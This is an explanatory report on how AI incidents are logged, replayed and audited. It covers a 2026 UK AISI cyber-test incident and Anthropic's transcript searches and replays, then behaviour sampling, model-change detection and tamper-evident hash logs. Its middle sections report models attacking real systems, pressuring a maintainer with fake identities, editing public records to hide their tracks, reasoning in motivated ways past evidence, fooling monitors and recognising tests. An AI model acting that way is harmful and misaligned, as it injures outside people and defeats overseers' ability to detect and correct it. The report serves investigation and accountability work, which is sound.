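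Even an accurate log entry for the displayed text normally records what the server sent, which may be more or less than the user saw. A phone app might show the first three lines of an answer and hide the warning underneath until the user taps "more", so the log would include a warning that the user may never have seen. A screenshot can instead leave out surrounding material, which was Google's complaint about screenshots of its AI Overviews. Recording the version of the app or page design would help to establish what was visible, as it would have helped PayPal to work out which sign-up screen each plaintiff had used.

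The shop knows which returns page was live, its chatbot supplier knows what the filter did, and the AI company knows which weights produced the answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in tests of AI agents, where the instructions come from the test, the scaffolding and the model's provider. This makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent received. If all the companies attach the same identifier to a request, their records are much easier to match. Timestamps alone are less reliable, because the companies' clocks may disagree. If the supplier's clock ran three seconds slow, the filter could appear to have deleted the sentence before the model wrote it.

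### Incidents that develop over many steps

The refund record covers one question and one answer. If the chatbot could also pay refunds, it might look up the order, read notes from an earlier conversation, check the payment and send the money. The software would run the model at each step and feed it the result of the previous step.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, therefore recommend describing an agent incident as a trajectory, the sequence of states that led to the one in which something went wrong. Drawing on 23 experts, they consider attacks on agents in particular, and they add three things to the records that Ezell and colleagues propose:

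- what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it
- which tasks it delegated, and to whom
- how any group of agents was organised and what messages they exchanged

If an agent saves notes for later use, the log must record when each note was written and where it came from, as well as when the agent read it. An attacker might get a false refund rule into the notes in March, and the agent might not use it until June. The June log would show the agent reading the rule, but only a record of the original write would show how it got there.

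The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events, though the EU has postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the relevant articles don't name specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could probably comply with a log that leaves out the step an investigator needs.

A log that records only the final result loses even more. Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs, and show how tests that measure only whether the agent succeeded can mislead. An agent may fix a software bug by understanding it or by finding the finished fix in the project's history. It may also fail because the test was faulty. When they read the logs of τ-Bench Airline, which tests how agents handle airline customers' requests, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused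 it to understate the agents' performance by nearly 50% on a measure of consistent success. They also recommend logging the grader's instructions and decisions, because the grader can be wrong.

### How AISI reviewed 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, needed such records when one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. In this cybersecurity test, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

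On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The actions began on 25 July, three days before the alert, so without stored transcripts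 AISI might never have found the earlier ones.

The records also showed what instructions each agent had received, which AISI needed to test whether its own mistake had led agents to go outside the exercise's limits. It had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so that the exercise seemed impossible to solve within those limits. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake may have contributed but can't be the whole cause.

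Public web pages would have been a poor substitute for the transcripts. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a snapshot taken afterwards would have preserved the edited version. To explain one agent's behaviour, an investigator may also need the logs of earlier agents. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

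The total of 19 depends on how AISI divided up the activity. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, which another investigator might reasonably count as a single incident. The figure of 10 out of 122 doesn't measure how often these models misbehave in normal use, because this was a very hard task with open internet access and no filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for cases it might have missed.

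### How Anthropic searched its stored transcripts

Anthropic searched many more transcripts of its own tests for incidents, and its first search missed one. The company began with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic reports that an AI-assisted search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the company disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff discovered another set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

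The transcript of the fourth incident already existed, but the first search had not covered it. The models' instructions would not have helped anyone choose the right transcripts, because in all four incidents Claude was told that it had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An investigator had to look at the tool results to see that the models were online.

Anthropic then broadened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity and from training. It worked in two stages:

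1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

This found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

A broad first scan that uses few resources suits this kind of search. As Kirgis and colleagues explain, investigators looking for a rare event can easily check a few suspected cases by hand, so they should mainly try not to miss any. Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring but a weak test, because a search with only an 80% chance of catching each serious incident would still catch all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The search could also miss any incident that didn't leave the signs the first scan was looking for.

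### What replays can test

One way to test a suspected cause is to remove one line of a system prompt and replay the exchange, and the same method works for other parts of a system. In the refund case, the shop could test the filter without running the model. It would put the logged raw output through the filter twice, once unchanged and once with "in the sale" changed to "at a reduced price". If the filter removes the second sentence only from the unchanged version, the shop has found the cause.

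Replaying an agent is harder, because it needs an environment to act in. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had tried to get the malicious code accepted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. During a long task, the software running the agent periodically replaces the earlier steps with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary from the incident transcript, stopping just before the model submitted the code, and then edited the summary. They let Mythos 5 continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the tool responses, based on the original transcripts, so the model's actions could not affect anyone.

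The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it lacked this information, adding it should have stopped the attack. Starting at about four edits, when the researchers asked the model separately, it said more than half the time that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise. But with 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but adding the instruction clearly had an effect that adding the evidence alone did not.

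Anthropic ran similar replays of one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. At the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said so from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the researchers instead added a line stating that the system the model had reached was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

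The position of an instruction also mattered. The researchers reminded the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An investigator who didn't know where the reminder appeared could easily misjudge how much effect it should have had. A log therefore has to keep the order of the input as well as its contents. It also has to keep any summary that replaced earlier steps, because the full transcript would then include material that was no longer in the model's input.

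### What replays cannot establish

A replay shows only what a model tends to do under certain conditions, so it can't establish what the model did during the incident. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, eventually recognised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model continued the attack in most runs. An investigator who had the replays but no log of the ending would probably have concluded that the model had carried on.

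Pustozerova and colleagues treat reproducing an incident and collecting forensic evidence as different aims. Evidence of what happened requires the original log entry, and someone may have to prove that nobody altered it. To test what caused the incident, an investigator needs the complete input and a working copy of the model, but can learn something even if the output never matches the original exactly.

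The replays have weaknesses. A replay that starts in the middle of an incident includes what the model had already done, which Anthropic warns may account for some of the bad behaviour that follows. Simulated tool replies can't exactly match the real environment, and a model may notice. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because that model so often treated the environment as simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack, but its reasoning more often suggested that it might be being tested, so it might have acted differently outside a test.

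Both organisations also used AI models to classify many of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check every classification by hand. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited replays, because a classifier that is somewhat too strict should be too strict with both, and the difference between them will still be meaningful.

### Why a model's stated reasoning may not reveal the cause

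Many models write out their reasoning before they act, usually called the chain of thought. Anthropic relied on this text in July when it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company later withdrew that explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

One experiment helped change Anthropic's view. Anthropic took the results that tools had returned to Mythos 5 during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the rest it didn't address whether the system was real. The model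 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it went wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in AISI's case. They list 15 kinds of argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, none of which supported that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they describe their evidence for that as relatively indirect.

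The reasoning may also fail to mention harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, an investigator would find no record of the model considering it.

Asking a model to explain itself afterwards doesn't reliably fill gaps in a log. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgement 56% of the time. Anthropic also tried tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These tools gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but they can also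 produce false descriptions.

The written reasoning is still worth logging. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it, and it can reveal a false assumption or a plan that the final output doesn't show. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust is hard to reconcile with the explanation Anthropic withdrew. Replays seem a better test of why a model acted, since they don't depend on the model's account of itself.

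The same problem affects automated searches of logs. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's stored reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught Anthropic's other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The tool results elsewhere in the same log contained the evidence that it was real.

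## Dated samples of a model's behaviour and access to retired versions

AISI and Anthropic could search their transcripts because they had run the tests themselves. An outsider without access to an operator's logs has to make their own record. The closest equivalent to crawling is to send a fixed list of prompts to a deployed model on set dates and publish the answers, which together form a behaviour sample. Like a web snapshot, a behaviour sample is dated and comes from someone other than the operator. But the model generates each answer anew for the tester, whereas a crawler copies a page that other visitors can also see.

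*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) is probably the project that most resembles a web crawl. It put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and released the answers as a public dataset. Anyone can look up how one of those models described a candidate that autumn, even if the company has since retired the model.

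A crawler finds new pages by following links, but a tester has to think of every prompt. The AI Overview about Ashley MacIsaac would have appeared in a behaviour sample only if somebody had already been searching for that name regularly.

### What to ask and what to save

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to act as investors and decide whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent each of the 216 combinations 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model. The first round was on 14 September 2025, the second exactly a year later and the third five weeks after that.

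Of the four models in the first round, only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but that advantage had shrunk by about a fifth, and a separate advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini detected no further change in the third round, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

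The prompt files from 2025 and 2026 are identical byte for byte, so the wording of the prompts did not change. Facchini's records are weaker evidence of which model answered. In 2025 the program did not save the model name, a single field that each service returned with its answers, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. Only the program's code shows which version of GPT-4.1 it requested. A useful behaviour sample therefore needs the exact prompts, the full answers, the time, the settings, and the model name both as requested and as returned.

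A model's sampled behaviour can depend on the settings used. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it for self-interested behaviour and other faults. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose, so a tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed most of the decline.

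Requests sent through a developer interface normally leave out the app's system prompt and its memory of the user. Samples collected this way may therefore be weak evidence of what people saw in the app.

Kaplan recommends comparing two samples of the same unchanged model before looking for any change, since the difference between them measures the noise. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used a similar baseline. It describes daily sampling of chatbots in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, with two runs a day. When the chatbots scored presidential actions, their scores on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than their scores on the same day. This may mean that the chatbots were changing from day to day, but the order of the items may account for some of the difference, since it was the same in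 both runs on a given day and changed overnight.

### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

A sample can also show a real change but mislead people about what changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to developers. They set the temperature to 0.1, used the default system prompt, and published their prompts and the models' answers. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

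Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. In the version they examined, the test consisted of 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They also criticised the paper's coding test for counting code as a failure if the model had added explanatory text around it, and for never checking whether the code gave the right result.

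The percentages above come from the current version of the paper, which includes 500 non-primes. They show the March GPT-4 getting most primes and non-primes right, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice of non-primes probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all non-primes are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. The March version may have classified the easy ones correctly and guessed at the hard ones. Both sides agree that the June version behaved very differently, and they could argue about why because the answers were public. With only the scores, nobody could have checked whether the "failed" code worked.

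Facchini found another case where one measure would have misled people. Between DeepSeek's older and newer models, the advantage in funding rates for founders from elite universities rose from 7 percentage points to 33. Looking only at the amounts invested would have suggested an improvement, because the extra money these founders received when the model did invest fell from about €30,400 to about €9,400.

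### Detecting that a model has changed

Some tests skip the question of what a model does well or badly and ask only whether its answers still follow the same pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts by counting the positions at which a pair of answers has the same token. If *A*₁ is the average agreement between answers within the first set, *A*₂ the average within the second, and *B* the average between an answer from one set and an answer from the other, the difference between the sets is

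*D* = *A*₁ + *A*₂ − 2*B*.

Suppose answers from March agree with each other at 20 positions on average, answers from June agree with each other at 22, and a March answer agrees with a June answer at 15. Then *D* is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If the model had not changed, *D* would be close to zero. The tester can check whether 12 is more than chance would produce by shuffling the March and June labels many times and counting how often *D* is at least that large.

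Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had altered in known ways, for example by quantising them (storing the weights less precisely to save money). With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a single model offered by one company. All were supposed to serve Meta's open-weight Llama models, but 11 gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's own weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4.1, but they can compare its answers with ones they collected earlier.

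A positive result doesn't prove that the company replaced the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, apparently because companies use different software to run it. It also found the test much weaker than Gao and colleagues had. With smaller models, the test usually detected quantisation only slightly more often than it would raise a false alarm.

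*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester uses a trusted copy of the model to generate many answers to the same prompt, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The tester scores each answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's answer falls among those scores. If the service is running the same model, the positions of its answers over many prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. Clustering at one end indicates a difference from the trusted copy. The test requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders can use it only for open-weight models.

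Two projects have made it cheap to check for changes every day or even every hour. In the first, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. These endpoints return a token along with the probabilities of the leading candidates, and a lasting shift in those probabilities suggests a change in the model or the system running it. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes and asked four companies about some of the earlier ones. Two companies did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

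Most services don't return probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied in probability. Even at temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, recording that on 29 January the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. An earlier project that ran full benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

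A single token can show that something changed, but not whether the model now gives dangerous advice. The 2025 paper suggests using its method to trigger fuller investigations. That seems the best use of both methods, provided the tester already has a larger sample of the model's behaviour from before the change.

### What samples can prove about rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of exchanges, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent samples is

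1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 exchanges, 100 samples have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including it at least once. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 samples. If the behaviour never appears in *n* samples, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A clean result from 100 samples is therefore compatible with a rate of almost 3%, which would be very high for a serious harm in a product with millions of users.

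Detecting a change in a rare behaviour takes many more samples. A tester needs roughly 23,500 samples on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate has doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

These figures hold only if the prompts resemble what users send. A behaviour may occur once in 1,000 exchanges by chance, or because one user in 1,000 asks a question that always triggers it. Repeating a few prompts will eventually reveal the chance behaviour but may never reveal the one that depends on a particular question. Rewording a question helps only a little, because a model tends to answer the different versions similarly. For this reason, Kaplan wrote six versions of each question about self-interest and about accepting human oversight, but counted each group of six as one unit in the statistics.

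Samples can also show roughly when a behaviour changed, but like web page snapshots, they can miss a short-lived change. Someone who sampled ChatGPT every Wednesday would have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI began releasing it on a Thursday and had largely withdrawn it by the following Tuesday.

A sample can make a user's account of a conversation more or less believable, but it can't establish what the model said in that conversation. Suppose a tester had asked Air Canada's chatbot Jake Moffatt's question 1,000 times in November 2022. If 300 of the answers had given the wrong rule on bereavement fares, a tribunal would have had good reason to believe Moffatt even without the screenshot. If none of them had, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a chatbot answering the question for 10,000 customers would have misled about 30 of them, possibly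 including Moffatt.

### When operators or models recognise a test

A company that recognised a tester's prompts could send them to the original model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Hourly requests containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. The 2025 paper on log probabilities raises this possibility but reports no case of it, and points out that being caught would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A company can also prevent testing unintentionally. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through the intermediary OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there.

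Zhu and colleagues designed their test with dishonest companies in mind. It can use prompts that look like ordinary users' questions and never needs to repeat one. Repeated sampling with a fixed list is much easier to recognise, especially once the list is public, and a developer might accidentally train a later model on it. But if the tester keeps the prompts secret, nobody else can check the work. One compromise is to publish most of the prompts and a digest of the rest, so that the tester can later prove the hidden prompts did not change.

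The model may also recognise a test, as the models in AISI's replays sometimes seemed to. Kaplan found that the most test-like questions revealed just as much change as the others, but could not rule out that recognising the test had an effect. This problem distorts a comparison between two dates less if the model is equally likely to recognise the test both times. But if an update has made the model better at spotting tests, its answers could improve without any change in how it treats real users.

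### Prompts, changelogs and shared conversations on the web

Companies also publish pages about their models that ordinary web crawlers can copy. Anthropic posts dated system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has published Grok's since the incident in May 2025. Now that search caches have gone, a web archive is the most likely place to find an independent copy of such a page. A published prompt is still only the company's account of what it used. According to the 2025 paper, xAI's bot on X ran with a modified system prompt three times that year. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An archived copy of the official prompt would reveal such a change only if the company also made it in the published file.

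Changelogs and documentation help show when changes were made. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models and features by day. Google's changelog recorded on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Facchini, nothing in the model's response indicated the switch, so a user who never read the changelog could easily have missed it. Companies can edit these pages at any time, so archived copies are useful in a dispute over what a company promised.

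In the summer of 2025, crawlers also captured real conversations. ChatGPT let users create a public link to a chat and tick a box that allowed search engines to find it. Many of these chats appeared in Google's results, and some contained names, health problems or details of people's work and relationships. OpenAI removed the option at the end of July and worked to get the pages removed from search results, but copies remained in the Wayback Machine.

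Unlike a screenshot, an archived copy of a shared ChatGPT conversation can't show answers that the user edited in a browser, because OpenAI's server sent the page to the crawler. The copy still normally lacks the system prompt and the exact model version, and its archive date is when the crawler visited, which may be long after the conversation. Archived chats are also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT behaves in a particular way, because they include only conversations that somebody chose to share.

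The privacy harm was serious because many users apparently had not understood that strangers could find their chats. Users may also have named people who had never used ChatGPT. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves can learn more from a planned sample of its behaviour than from these chats, without exposing anyone.

### How companies retire model versions

A behaviour sample preserves answers only to the questions asked at the time. To ask new questions, an investigator needs the old version of the model, and companies regularly withdraw old versions. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the retirement date and "shutdown" once the model no longer accepts ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to a retired model fail with an error.

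Facchini compared the companies' policies on 29 October 2026 with what they had done in particular cases:

| Company | Minimum notice stated for generally available models | Notice in one recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement in Facchini's sample |
| Google | None for stable versions | About three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
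| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. Other cases have gone better, such as gpt-image-1-mini, an image model for which OpenAI gave almost exactly six months' notice of a shutdown on 1 December 2026. But Facchini found no contract that guaranteed customers a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. The companies promise notice in documentation that they can rewrite.

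OpenAI set different end dates for different forms of access to GPT-4o. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then restored it for paying users who said they needed more time. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with 15 days' notice and no change for developers at that point. However, VentureBeat reported that developers were already due to lose one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, on 16 February after about three months' notice. In October a poster on OpenAI's community forum complained that the company was shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 "without required notice".

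Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also keep a report on each model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models limits research.

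The promise to keep the weights means Anthropic can bring a model back, but it gives outside investigators no right to use one. They would need the company's cooperation or a legal order. AISI published its replays of Mythos 5 more than two months after the incident, which is longer than Anthropic's minimum notice period. An investigator who starts that late may find the model is no longer available.

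Open-weight models are easier to keep because anyone can store a copy. The weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 still existed after Together AI withdrew the model from the service Facchini had used. But running them on another company's servers might not have reproduced the service as it was in the first round, as the 11 mismatched Llama endpoints show.

### Why the weights are not the whole system

Running an old version's weights on new questions may produce different answers from those the product would have given. According to Facchini, Anthropic kept the same weights but added a new safety filter when it returned Claude Fable 5 to service on 1 July 2026. The filter might have blocked a dangerous answer in July that had reached users in early June, and the weights alone would not explain the difference. Likewise, in the sale coat example, someone who tested only the model would have concluded that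 the shop's chatbot gave correct advice.

Default settings can matter just as much. With the same weights, Kaplan's model behaved well or badly depending on whether it reasoned before answering. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were also outside the weights, so an investigator could have restored the model perfectly and found nothing wrong with it.

To keep an old version properly usable, a company would also have to save the software that ran it, the default settings, the filters, the definitions of its tools and every system prompt, with the dates each was in use. Most of these take little space compared with the weights, but old software may not run on new chips. Even then, the investigator would need the log to know what the model had received in a particular conversation.

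## How to prove that a log is unaltered and that the model wrote the text

A web archive usually has no stake in a dispute about a page it has copied, but the company that keeps a model's log is often the one under investigation. If Air Canada had produced a log in which its chatbot gave Jake Moffatt the correct rule, Moffatt's only evidence against it would have been a screenshot. The company's signature on each entry would not settle the dispute because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt comes from "the party whose cheating we want to detect".

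A log can be false in four ways. In the sale coat example, where a filter deleted the chatbot's warning about sale goods, the shop's log might have:

- an altered entry, if someone later put the warning back into the displayed text
- an invented entry, if someone added a second conversation in which the chatbot gave the warning
- an omitted entry, if someone deleted the conversation or the software never saved it
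- a misdated entry, if the log placed the conversation before a change in the returns policy

Hashes and timestamps can expose entries that someone changed, deleted or backdated. They can't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it, so an investigator may also need to test whether the model produced the text.

### A chain of hashes

Web archives use a hash function to compute the digests they store with their copies, and a log can do the same. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing one comma gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

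A company can log digests instead of the text. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this by default for the prompts it sends to a model and the responses it receives. A user who kept the exact text could prove that it matched the log, but a retyped copy with a different apostrophe would not match. If every copy were lost, nobody could recover the text from the digest. Short answers are easy to guess, though, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to hash the text together with a random value. The company keeps this value secret until it has to prove what the text was.

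In a hash chain, each digest is computed from the new entry and the previous digest. In a toy version, each entry is a number, and you compute its digest by multiplying the previous digest by 31, adding the entry, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous digest.

Suppose a shop gives customers 14 days to return goods, but its chatbot tells three customers that they have 14, 30 and 14 days. The shop later changes the second entry to hide the mistake:

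| Entry | Original days | Original digest | Days after the change | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 30 | 76 | 14 | 60 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 | 14 | 31 |

If the shop changes only the entry, it no longer matches the stored digest, 76. The shop can fix this by recalculating that digest and every later one. The log's digests are then 14, 60 and 31, which match the entries, so nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But an outsider who had kept the original final digest, 42, would know the log had changed because it now ends in 31.

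The shop could cheat the toy rule by also changing the third entry to 25, which would give 42 again. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows how to find a replacement entry that gives a chosen digest.

The outsider's digest protects only the entries that came before it, so it has to be recent. Someone who collected the digest after the first entry would hold 14, which fits both versions of the log. A shop that hands over a digest every midnight can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. The digest also shows only that something has changed, not what the original entry was.

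The outsider could be a regulator, a customer or a web archive. If a company posted its latest digest on a public page every day, the Wayback Machine could keep dated snapshots of that page. The snapshots would help verify the company's private log without exposing any conversation in it.

### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

To check one entry in a long chain, an outsider has to recalculate every digest after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining the digests in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one digest, the root, remains.

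*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, has an example tree with seven entries. If the entries' digests are D1 to D7, then D12 is the digest of D1 and D2 together. Pairing the rest the same way gives D34 and D56, with D7 left over. At the next level, D12 and D34 are hashed into D1234, and D56 and D7 into D567. Hashing those two gives the root.

A customer whose conversation is entry 4 can compute D4 from the text. To prove that the entry is in the log, the company sends D3, D12 and D567, and the customer works upwards:

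1. D3 and D4 give D34.
2. D12 and D34 give D1234.
3. D1234 and D567 give the root.

If the result matches the root that an outsider holds, the log contains the conversation, word for word. The customer can check this without seeing anyone else's conversation. For a log with a million entries, the company would send only about 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The company can also use the tree to prove that it has only added entries to the log. When the seventh entry arrives, the company sends D1234, D56 and D7. An outsider combines the first two to get the old six-entry root, then uses all three to get the new one. If the company had changed an earlier entry, it could not find digests that gave both roots.

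Certificate Transparency uses such trees to monitor the organisations that issue certificates to websites. A certificate helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, so a criminal who obtained one for a bank's address could impersonate the bank. Issuers submit certificates to public logs, which return a signed timestamp for each one they accept. Chrome and Safari reject most certificates without these timestamps. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. Anyone with a signed timestamp can ask the log's operator to prove that the certificate is in the log, and if the operator can't, that is evidence of a fault.

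A chatbot operator could copy much of this by sending a signed receipt with every answer and publishing a new root each day. With a receipt, Moffatt could have required Air Canada to prove that the conversation was still in its log or explain why it was missing.

The precedent is weaker for chatbots. Issuers have a strong reason to log every certificate, because browsers reject unlogged ones, but a chatbot's answer can mislead its reader even if nobody logs it. Chat logs are also private, so outsiders can't check them for missing or invented entries.

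Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. A chatbot company could similarly give one root to a regulator and another to a customer. The regulator and the customer would discover this only by comparing roots, which is easier if the company must post a single root in public.

### Conversations that never reached the log

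If an engineer switches logging off for an hour, the hash chain or tree will still pass every check, because it covers only the entries it received. Finding the missing hour requires a separate count of the conversations.

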